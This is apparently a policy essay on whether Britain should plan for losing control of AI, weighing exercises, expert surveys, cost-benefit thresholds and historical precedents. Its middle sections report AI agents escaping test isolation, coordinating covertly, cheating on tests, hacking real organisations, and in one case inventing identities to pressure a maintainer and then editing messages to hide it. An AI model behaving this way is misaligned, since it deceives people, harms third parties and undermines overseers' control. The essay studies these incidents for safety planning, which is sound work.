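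In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to ready forces in case China also moved in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible. They could not do both, and a government that guessed wrong could start a confrontation with a country whose cooperation it urgently needed.

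This makes a strong case for preparing to identify the source of an attack quickly, and the same skills would help against human attackers. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres is not really a no-regret option, because a false alarm could do serious harm, for example by leaving a hospital without its records.

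The players repeatedly found that they lacked basic knowledge. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which infrastructure that was, so they used the government's standard list of critical sectors instead. They doubted that the United States could shut down particular kinds of robots or vehicles, many of them imported, without shutting down all of them. Private companies had most of the expertise needed to analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Players in one run also pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise a response.

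Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted to ask people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed. They agreed only that the government should have a message ready. AI companies seem to have a similar worry. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the industry was preparing for worst cases.

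These exercises are good evidence of what people would want in a crisis, but much weaker evidence of whether it would work. The designers decided in advance that the agents would spread everywhere by the second half. No player had a response plan, so nobody could compare groups with and without one. Smith and colleagues intend to run later versions in which players can identify the attacker quickly or criticise a plan written beforehand. If players with a plan made no better decisions than players without one, the case for writing plans would be much weaker.

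### Where a response stops being useful

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. Michael Vermeer, who helped to write the report on the exercises, reached a similar conclusion in a separate RAND paper in November 2025. He found that the existing technical options against a rogue AI system that had already spread around the world would work only under demanding conditions and were unlikely to be reliable or effective. Specialised AI tools for fighting such a system remain speculative and could themselves escape control. He concluded that countries should coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take large risks and probably not do enough.

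Defenders of the present priorities can use this finding to argue for spending the money on prevention instead. Gruetzemacher would also do this where recovery is impossible, but he adds that better security could make some of those cases recoverable. For example, he would like large power systems to keep physical off-switches that no software can override. This is a kind of prevention, but infrastructure agencies would have to do much of it because AI developers could not.

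At the other end of the range, responders can clearly act, and two companies have done so without needing a national plan. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions an incident, separate from the breach, in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI paused the model. Hugging Face recovered from the breach, which was the larger incident. It replaced stolen credentials, hired outside investigators and told law enforcement agencies, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

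A national plan would therefore be most valuable when an incident has become too large for one company to handle but can still be contained. How often responders catch an incident at this stage depends on detection. Suppose a plan would halve the damage if responders found the system on the first day, but would achieve nothing after that. If they found one system in five that quickly, the plan would reduce the average damage by 10%. If better monitoring raised this to three in five, the same plan would reduce it by 30%. A government that writes a plan without improving detection may rarely be able to use it.

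The July incident shows how much room there is for improvement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams noticed in late May that an agent had used the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of the agents' actions. The break-in at Hugging Face began within about a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July.

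### An unreleased model on rented computers

An example shows what planners would have to settle. Mengesha and colleagues propose a scenario in which an unreleased model has copied itself out of its developer's systems and is running on computers rented from a cloud company. Suppose the developer is in London and the incident happens in December 2026.

| Task | Who could do it | What is unsettled |
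|---|---|---|
| Notice the copy | The developer, the cloud company or a victim | What companies must report if there has been no ordinary cyberattack |
| Confirm what it is | The developer, with the AI Security Institute | How fast officials could get the model and the cloud company's records |
| Own the response | The science department, the National Cyber Security Centre or the Cabinet Office | No published document names one |
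| Stop the copy | The cloud company, by choice or under orders | Whether ministers could give the order under existing law |
| Keep services running | Departments, hospitals and local bodies | What to do if the system is still spreading |

The cloud company might be the first to notice, perhaps because of an odd payment or an unusual amount of computing. But it would see only a customer running a large AI model, as many of its customers do. The developer could recognise the model but might not know that a copy had left its systems. The two would have to share what they knew, and at present they might not think to call each other. A 24-hour phone line, staffed by someone who could put them in touch, would cost very little.

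Next, somebody would have to find out whether the model had copied itself or someone had stolen it. The RAND players faced a version of this problem, and here too the answer would change who should be involved. A theft is mainly a matter for the police and possibly the intelligence agencies. If the model had copied itself, the developer's engineers would matter more, because they know how it behaves and what it might do next.

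It is hard to decide who should lead the response. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told a UK parliamentary committee that a crisis response has to run through government departments because they hold the statutory powers. The Prime Minister's new AI committee could make decisions, but it would need a department to carry them out. Ministers could announce in one paragraph that they would follow the Cabinet Office's usual arrangement for other risks. The science department might then lead while there was one known copy of the AI, and hand over to the centre of government if hospitals or banks began to lose their computers.

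The government might not need legal powers at first, because a cloud company that understood the danger would probably close the account voluntarily, after saving the records investigators needed to look for other copies. Legal powers would matter if the company doubted the warning, or if it feared being sued by other customers who depended on services running on the same computers. Because ministers' existing powers are in doubt, the company's lawyers would be unlikely to accept, at short notice, a minister's assurance that the government had the authority to act.

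If the rented computers were abroad, a British order might have no force. Officials would have to persuade another government to act on evidence that it could not easily check. The RAND players wanted a back channel to China for this reason, and wanted it in place before the crisis so that each side would already know something about the threat. Britain would need similar contacts in the countries where large cloud companies keep their computers. It could set them up without knowing whether a model will escape or which one it might be.

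## How strong the evidence for the risk is

A minister could accept that officials can write a useful plan for loss of control and still decline to order one because the evidence for the danger seems too thin. Nobody has lost control of an AI system in the full sense, so planners have no past cases to count. They do have experts' estimates and a growing record of how AI systems behave. Most of that record dates from 2026, so an official deciding in 2024 had much less evidence than one deciding in December 2026.

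### What experts think the chances are

The most detailed recent estimates come from a panel of 272 experts in 37 countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

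Each expert was given a list of 24 AI risks and rated only the ones they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and again assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

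The category closest to loss of control is "AI misalignment". It covers systems that act against the goals or values of their designers or users, possibly by deceiving people, seeking power or copying themselves. On average, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with pragmatic efforts and about 17% under business as usual. For a separate category covering dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying, the averages were 12% and 21.5%.

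Both misalignment figures fall in the same likelihood band of the British register as a pandemic. They aren't reliable enough to settle the argument about priorities, though they would nearly settle it if planners could take them at face value.

These figures aren't estimates of loss of control. One panellist's example of misalignment was an agent deleting an aviation authority's passenger records, which could cause mayhem without anyone struggling to regain control of the agent. Some events that meet the financial threshold also might not seem catastrophic to a British planner. If an AI system did $100 billion of damage worldwide, Britain's share might be a few billion.

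All 24 risks also kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic efforts. The list includes chatbots that expose people to toxic content and systems that work less accurately for some groups than for others. Both are real problems, but a 5% chance that either one will kill a million people or do comparable damage by 2030 is hard to believe. Some panellists may have put a few points in every box, as people tend to when a form has five, which would have inflated the 9% figure for misalignment.

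An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Suppose 20 experts in a panel of 100 put the chance at 80% and the other 80 put it at 1%. The average would be 16.8%, almost exactly the business-as-usual figure, though nobody on the panel believed it. Saeri and colleagues do report that members disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and that misalignment was one of the categories where they disagreed more. One panellist expected models to be able to complete a week or two of a software engineer's work by 2030, enough for a sustained attack on infrastructure. Another doubted that AI tools could yet form their own goals.

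Who took part may also have skewed the results. The team could track responses for 826 of the people it invited, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Someone who worries about AI is more likely to fill in a long survey about its dangers, and people who specialise in a danger tend to worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their data allow a partial check, because they asked the whole panel to pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Dangerous capabilities was also in the top five, but misalignment was not.

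The hardest problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting events like this. A weather forecaster who says "10%" every day soon learns whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. An expert on losing control of AI gets no such feedback, and what happens by 2030 may not show whose estimate was better. If one expert says 17%, another says 1%, and nothing happens, both can claim to have been right, since even the first gave an 83% chance that nothing would happen.

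An earlier exercise shows that estimates depend heavily on the question asked and who answers it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events) estimated the chances of various disasters. They made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute published them in 2023. The AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it well below 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

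The Delphi study's 17% is about 50 times the top of that range. Most of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined, so it doesn't show that the risk grew fiftyfold in three years. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Still, an official who looked up the subject in 2023 would have found a danger near the bottom of the British likelihood scale but far beyond the top of the impact scale.

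Individual experts sometimes give much higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Hubinger has inside knowledge of a leading AI company, but he also chose to work on the problem, and journalists are more likely to report alarming estimates.

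Saeri and colleagues say that their estimates agree with public forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. Dividing the misalignment figures by ten would lower them to between 0.9% and 1.7%, which still scores 2 or 3 out of 5 on the British scale. So planners can't use the estimates to decide whether AI should rank above a flood, but the estimates make it hard to insist that the chance of serious harm is negligible.

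### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

Until 2026 most of the evidence about AI behaviour came from deliberate experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave the results of two years of the British government's own testing. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes Narayan, the AI minister, welcoming the report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the debate. In summer 2026 three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets. None of these disclosures came in time for the 2026 risk register, which appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced its break-in.

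OpenAI published its full account on 26 August. In May and June it had been training research models it did not intend to release. It meant to isolate many of the agents from the internet and from one another, but on 12 May one of them left a note asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. In July the company used these models in a hacking test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks began to share discoveries, divide up the work and look for answers on other companies' computers. They took control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

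Much of this was pointless, because most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they wrongly concluded the test would also check how they had found them. Some noted that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, and some withdrew. One held back until another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, then continued.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's account of the early signs in May and June.

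Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing old records after OpenAI's first disclosure. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that the models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026).

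The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute's officials wrote that deception of this kind had until recently been largely theoretical.

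| Organisation | When the behaviour began | When the organisation understood it | What alerted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-May, during training | 19–20 July | A security alert |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | A search of old test records |
| AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data transfers |

The delays are probably the most useful evidence here for an emergency planner. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing, and Anthropic took about three, even though both employ some of the world's leading specialists in AI safety. The institute took three days, and an agent had already contacted strangers by then.

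It is much harder to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, according to a company count quoted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026). At the institute, one of the same models, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and, in some runs, misdescribed the task so that it seemed impossible by permitted means. Neither rate is much help in estimating how often agents would behave this way in an ordinary office, where conditions are quite different.

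The three reports are also less independent than they look. All of them concern hacking tests. Anthropic's report and the institute's both include Mythos 5, and OpenAI's and the institute's both include GPT-5.6 Sol. The sudden cluster in July arose partly because people had started looking.

### Two readings of the same incidents

Narayan told Parliament on 7 September that the agents had reached real systems, and that in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days. He warned that AI advancing faster than the means of controlling it could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security. But he thought known precautions would almost certainly have stopped every incident, and pointed out that all of them had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced.

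The reassuring part has good support. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the test more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

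The main problem with the reassurance is that the companies knew about these measures and had not applied them. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests in which this happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Narayan himself told MPs that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards where they operated. The measures can prevent many incidents, but emergency planners have to allow for companies that don't use them.

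All of this happened in testing, but that is not very reassuring, because a loss of control could easily start before a model is released. Developers train and test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. In its report, the AI Security Institute similarly warned of harm from capable agents in internal research, as well as from misuse of public models.

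According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That suspicion is reasonable when a company describes its own product as dangerously capable, but it doesn't fit the facts well. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had connected its own models to it, and the AI Security Institute is a government body that doesn't sell models.

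A better objection is that none of these incidents was a loss of control. The institute ended its test within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI could quarantine the model mainly responsible. The agents were trying to pass tests, and nothing in these accounts suggests a lasting plan to escape human authority. The institute's officials could not say for certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incidents do show, however, that AI agents can do several of the things a loss of control would probably involve, including getting past barriers, working together in secret and deceiving people, and that they sometimes do so without anyone asking them to. A sceptic could reasonably have called this speculation before the summer.

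### Reports from ordinary users

There was already some evidence from outside the laboratory. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a study of scheming-related incidents "in the wild", based on user reports about products from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes several. One system deleted and archived large numbers of emails without the user's consent, then admitted that it had broken explicit instructions. Another, told not to change some computer code, set up a second process to change it. Others tried to pressure the people they were dealing with.

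A count of such reports is weak evidence about how often AI systems misbehave. People post about the strange things an agent does and rarely about the routine tasks it completes. Outsiders usually can't see the full record, so they may not be able to tell deliberate scheming from a mistake or a made-up story. The count could also rise because people are using agents more. If people ran five times as many agents this spring as last autumn and reported five times as many incidents, the agents would be behaving no worse.

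The collection is still useful because it shows that agents sometimes ignore instructions in normal use, with the usual safeguards switched on. In August the AI Security Institute said it had no clear indication of activity like its own incident outside testing. The findings are compatible because deleting someone's emails is very different from inventing several people to deceive a stranger. An emergency planner would want to know whether the first behaviour tends to lead to the second as models improve, which a count of user reports can't show.

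### The AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), directors of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave their view on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Both passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

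Part of their case was how quickly AI systems were getting better at hacking. The institute measures how long a hacking task an AI system can complete without help. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it had once found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over two years, a length that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold.

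This is good evidence of what AI systems can do, but weaker evidence of what they will do. A model that can hack for longer is more dangerous if it escapes, and may find it easier to escape, but the trend does not show that it will try. Burnham also warned the committee that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. Those attacks are a serious problem for Britain, but they are mostly evidence of misuse by people.

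The letter is compatible with Narayan's reassurance in September. Narayan was talking about past incidents with models that existed in the summer, while De Zoete and Burnikell were talking about much stronger models that may arrive soon. Known measures that could have stopped those incidents may still fail against the stronger models.

Ministers set up the institute to tell them about exactly this kind of risk, and it has tested more of the leading models than almost any other public body. A sceptic could fairly point out that a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work is not evidence that they will fail, and that the directors run an institute whose importance grows with the danger. AJ Bell's report also mentions a Financial Times story that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, so even the government's best-informed advisers may be working with incomplete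 evidence. As of late November, the directors had given ministers a direct warning with no probability attached. A planner can't turn that into a score, but it would be strange to ignore it.

### Whether loss of control faces a higher standard of proof

Officials do not always require a precedent before they plan for a risk, though defenders of the present priorities often treat the lack of one as the main weakness in the case for planning for AI loss of control. Severe space weather, in which eruptions from the sun disrupt power grids, satellites and radio, has been on the British risk register for years. A huge storm disrupted telegraph lines in 1859, and a smaller one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989, but no country with a modern power grid has been through a storm as large as the 1859 one. Officials plan for a storm of that size even though published estimates of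 its chance in a given decade range from below 2% to about 12%.

The evidence for space weather is much stronger than the evidence for AI loss of control. Scientists understand how a solar storm damages a power grid, and they can use long records of smaller storms to estimate how often a larger one will occur. Nobody knows how to use incidents such as an agent cheating on a test to estimate the likelihood of a system that no one can stop. These incidents might be early versions of a loss of control, or they might be a temporary engineering problem, like the boiler explosions that killed many people in the early decades of steam power and became rare once engineers learned to build safer boilers.

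The register's entry for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries is a closer comparison. This has never happened, so the evidence for it can only be near misses, expert judgment and an account of how one mistake might lead to the next. Officials have roughly the same kinds of evidence for loss of control, but the AI incidents came less close to disaster. In some nuclear alarms, one more wrong decision might have started a war. After the AI Security Institute's agent approached the software maintainer, many more things would have had to go wrong before anybody lost control.

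British assessors already judge malicious risks such as terrorism by intent, capability and vulnerability rather than by how often they have occurred. By those criteria, the evidence about AI is strong on capability, which the government measures itself, and reasonably good on vulnerability, since agents got into several organisations that met the relevant standards. It is weakest on intent, because terrorist groups announce their aims, whereas the agents of summer 2026 broke rules to finish tasks that people had given them. Even without hostility, though, a system can become a threat if it treats its overseers as an obstacle, much as some of these agents treated the controls around them.

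Saeri and colleagues argue that comparing AI with other risks supports giving it higher priority, because many systems of risk management, such as those for dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The argument is weakened by the difference in evidence behind the estimates. A dam engineer uses flood records, inspections and the history of other dams, while Saeri and colleagues averaged the beliefs of people who agreed to answer a survey. Governments can reasonably respond to the two estimates differently, but they can't reasonably treat the survey estimate as zero.

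When Jarvis explained the government's approach in February 2026, he said the register already dealt with AI as a chronic risk. He did not say the evidence was too weak, so it would be unfair to accuse British officials of openly holding AI to a stricter standard of evidence than other risks. The register's confidence ratings also allow for weak evidence, so officials could publish a likelihood for loss of control and mark their confidence in it as low. If they required a past case first, they would be asking for more evidence than they did for nuclear miscalculation. A sceptic could more reasonably ask for evidence that an incident involving an AI agent can grow into something nobody can contain, which no one had produced by December 2026.

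## What planning costs and what it displaces

Weak evidence can justify a cheap precaution more easily than an expensive one, so the argument over priorities depends partly on cost. Defenders of the present priorities say planning for loss of control would take money and staff from more likely emergencies. They may be right, but how much this matters depends on what the planning costs and what it achieves.

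### How likely the event has to be

Suppose a programme costs C pounds a year and would avert a share r of the damage, L, if an AI system escaped control. If the yearly probability of an escape is p, the programme saves p × r × L in an average year. It is worth having if that is more than C, so p must be greater than C ÷ (r × L).

In an invented example, a programme costs £50 million a year and a loss-of-control event would cause £100 billion of damage. If the programme averted 1% of that damage, it would save £1 billion if the event happened, so the event would need a yearly probability above 5% to justify the programme. If it averted 10%, the break-even probability would fall to 0.5%. The table gives the break-even probability for some other combinations at the same cost.

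| Loss | Preparation averts 1% | Preparation averts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | 50% a year | 5% a year |
| £100 billion | 5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| £1 trillion | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year |

Two officials who agreed that the chance was 1% a year could still disagree about whether to accept the £100 billion case, because one had more faith in the plan. Most of the public argument is about the probability, but a tenfold error in estimating what a plan could achieve would distort the calculation just as much, and governments can do more about it. In the earlier example of a plan that works only on the first day, better monitoring raised the share averted from 10% to 30%, which would lower the break-even probability from 0.5% to about 0.17%.

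The available expert estimates don't settle the matter. The Delphi panel's average estimates for a catastrophe from AI misalignment, 9% and 17% over five years, equal roughly 1.9% and 3.7% a year. Both are well above 0.5% and below 5%. If the true figures are a tenth of those, they fall below both thresholds. The panel was also considering worldwide damage, of which Britain might bear a small part.

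The formula favours the critics because it compares the programme only with doing nothing, whereas the defenders compare it with the best alternative use of the money. If flood defences would return £4 for every pound spent (another invented figure), an AI programme would have to do equally well, and its break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 2%. The critics' case is stronger if £30 million of the £50 million would be worth spending anyway because the same team could deal with cyberattacks. Only the other £20 million would then need justifying, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%.

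Governments rarely publish comparisons of the cost of accepting a major risk with the cost of reducing it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) recommended that they do so for each major risk at least every three years. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found no evidence that ministers had agreed before 2020 how much pandemic risk they were willing to accept. Without such a decision, officials can call almost any level of spending proportionate.

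### When the possible loss is enormous

An advocate of planning might object that £100 billion is far too low, since loss of control could kill everyone. If the loss were a million times larger, the break-even probability in the 1% case would fall from 5% to one in 20 million a year, and almost any programme would break even.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magic powers to prevent a vast amount of suffering. You don't believe him, but he can keep promising more until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the wallet. A decision rule that requires you to hand it over is flawed. If governments followed the same rule, anyone who described a terrible enough catastrophe could claim the whole budget.

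With losses this large, the result of an expected-value calculation depends on numbers that nobody can estimate. Experts can't tell a one-in-20-million chance from a one-in-20-billion chance, or say whether a plan would avert a millionth of the harm or none of it. The plan might also make things very slightly worse, for example by teaching a hostile system how responders would behave, and multiplying that tiny chance by an enormous loss would give an overwhelming case against planning.

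The best reply is that the case for a modest plan doesn't need such numbers. An official can leave out extinction and use a loss of a size that Britain has already experienced. The National Audit Office put the estimated lifetime cost of the government's announced Covid-19 measures at £370 billion as of July 2021, so £100 billion is not an extreme figure for a very bad national emergency. The break-even probability of 0.5% a year comes to about 2.5% over five years, which scores 3 out of 5 on the British likelihood scale. People can reasonably disagree about whether loss of control is that likely, but planners routinely deal with probabilities of this size.

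### What different measures would cost

"Planning for loss of control" could mean a few meetings or a ban on training large models, and the cost objection applies very differently to each. The figures below are invented to illustrate plausible differences in scale and are based on an assumed loss of £100 billion.

| Measure | Cost a year | Share of loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
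| Name a responsible official and run an exercise | £1 million | 1% | 0.1% a year |
| Keep a standing response team | £50 million | 10% | 0.5% a year |
| Restrict AI development | £3 billion | 30% | 10% a year |

Naming an official costs almost nothing, though the official needs some time to do the job. The British government already has the planning systems for this, including central operational plans for its catastrophic risks. Exercises take more staff time. Winter Willow, a pandemic exercise in 2007, involved over 5,000 people, and if each gave up one working day, it used more than 20 years of one person's working time. But the RAND exercises on rogue AI took two hours and about a dozen players each. The UK Government has proposed one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. Using one of these for AI would displace an exercise on some other emergency, which is a real but small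 loss.

Cost does not seem a good enough reason to reject the cheapest measure, which is deciding in advance who would be in charge. An opponent would have to believe that loss of control is extremely unlikely, or that knowing who is in charge would make almost no difference.

Whether to fund a standing team is a harder decision. The published British figures don't show what such a team, or a loss-of-control plan, would cost. The closest is £115 million for the agent incident team and AI biosecurity together, which Narayan did not split between them. If half of it paid for the incident team over, say, four years, the team would cost about £14 million a year. The other sums that ministers cited that autumn are mainly for cyber defence, though November's £500 million, which the Prime Minister's Office said was on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, also covers testing frontier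 AI.

A team of this sort would have work to do while it waited, because agent incidents already happen. That weakens the objection, but British officials have raised another. They told the National Audit Office that they don't keep a plan for every emergency in the national assessment, partly because a detailed government plan can discourage businesses from making their own preparations, such as buying insurance. An AI company might similarly spend less on containing its models if it expected a public team to respond when containment failed. Ministers could reduce this problem by making developers pay for the response or prove that they can shut down their own systems.

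The cost objection is strongest against restricting AI development. Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so the £3 billion in the table assumes that restrictions would reduce output by only 0.1%. The cost could be much larger if AI speeds up medical research or raises productivity, and people would pay it every year whether or not a system ever escaped. Restrictions in Britain alone might also reduce the risk very little, since other countries could keep training the same models.

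The 24 American specialists whom Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked to assess 11 kinds of measure for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* were also sceptical. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions as the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But they judged whether the measures were desirable and feasible without adding up their costs, and they answered in early 2025, well before the agent incidents of summer 2026.

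Advocates of restrictions on AI usually rely on the possibility of extinction, where cost-benefit calculations are least reliable. They may still be right, since no emergency plan helps if recovery is impossible. But a minister can order an emergency exercise without accepting their argument, and the cost of restrictions is no reason to refuse the exercise.

### When Brexit planning displaced pandemic work

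The defenders' worry about displacement has a precedent. In 2018 and 2019, the British government prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union under the name Operation Yellowhammer. In January 2019, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told a minister that it had "paused all other activity" apart from a few essential tasks. By March, 56 of its 94 full-time-equivalent staff were working on a no-deal exit.

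Pandemic preparation suffered as officials paused or postponed several pieces of work, including the scheduling of an influenza exercise for 2019–20. Reed reports in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* that the health department slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 workstreams, including one on preparing care homes for severe influenza. The board overseeing pandemic readiness across government did not meet for a year. Its chair had reminded members in November 2018 that prioritising one thing should not mean neglecting others, but a unit of 94 people could hardly avoid neglecting some work.

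By June 2020, officials had not dealt with 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, the 2016 influenza exercise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the work would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer. The programme was already two years behind schedule, and the inquiry also blamed bureaucracy, lost institutional memory and a lack of outside scrutiny.

The Brexit planning proved useful even though Britain eventually left with a deal. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could be moved to the pandemic response. Officials had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. Dowden had reason to defend his own department's decisions, but officials gave the National Audit Office similar accounts of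 reusing committees, training and operations centres. The audit office still concluded that the episode cast doubt on the government's capacity to handle several emergencies at once.

Yellowhammer is good evidence that emergency planners are scarce and that a big new task can crowd out their other work, but it is weaker evidence against a small AI plan. If two of those 94 people had spent the year on loss of control, 2% of the unit would have been unavailable for other work, compared with the 60% that moved to Brexit. The work that displaced pandemic planning also concerned an urgent political event with a date. Officials are more likely to drop planning for a danger with no date when the next crisis arrives. The Cabinet Office's evidence to the inquiry listed at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced it to rearrange its priorities.

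A plan also needs upkeep, which governments can easily overlook when estimating its cost. In early 2020, officials reviewed 76 pandemic continuity plans from departments and other public bodies and judged that 82% could not meet the demands of a real incident. The same share showed no evidence of having been tested in an exercise in the previous year. Anyone proposing another plan ought to budget for keeping it usable or say which existing plan to drop.

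### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

Acting on a false alarm can do more harm than preparing for one. In February 1976, a new influenza virus spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Within weeks, American health officials decided to offer vaccination to the whole population (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters at the end of the season, which would have prevented them from restarting production for months.

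The reasoning was close to the break-even argument. A memo to the health secretary said the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Congress approved $137 million, and the programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix.

Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* puts the number at 450. *Clinician*'s *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions 25 reported deaths and quotes health officials' estimate of about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk would have been small compared with the benefit in a pandemic, but none had come, and officials suspended the programme on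 16 December. The new health secretary later dismissed the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC).

That director was Sencer. He and Millar still defended the decision 30 years later, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their argument is reasonable. Officials could not have known in March that the virus would disappear, and if they had waited for it to spread, the vaccine might have come too late.

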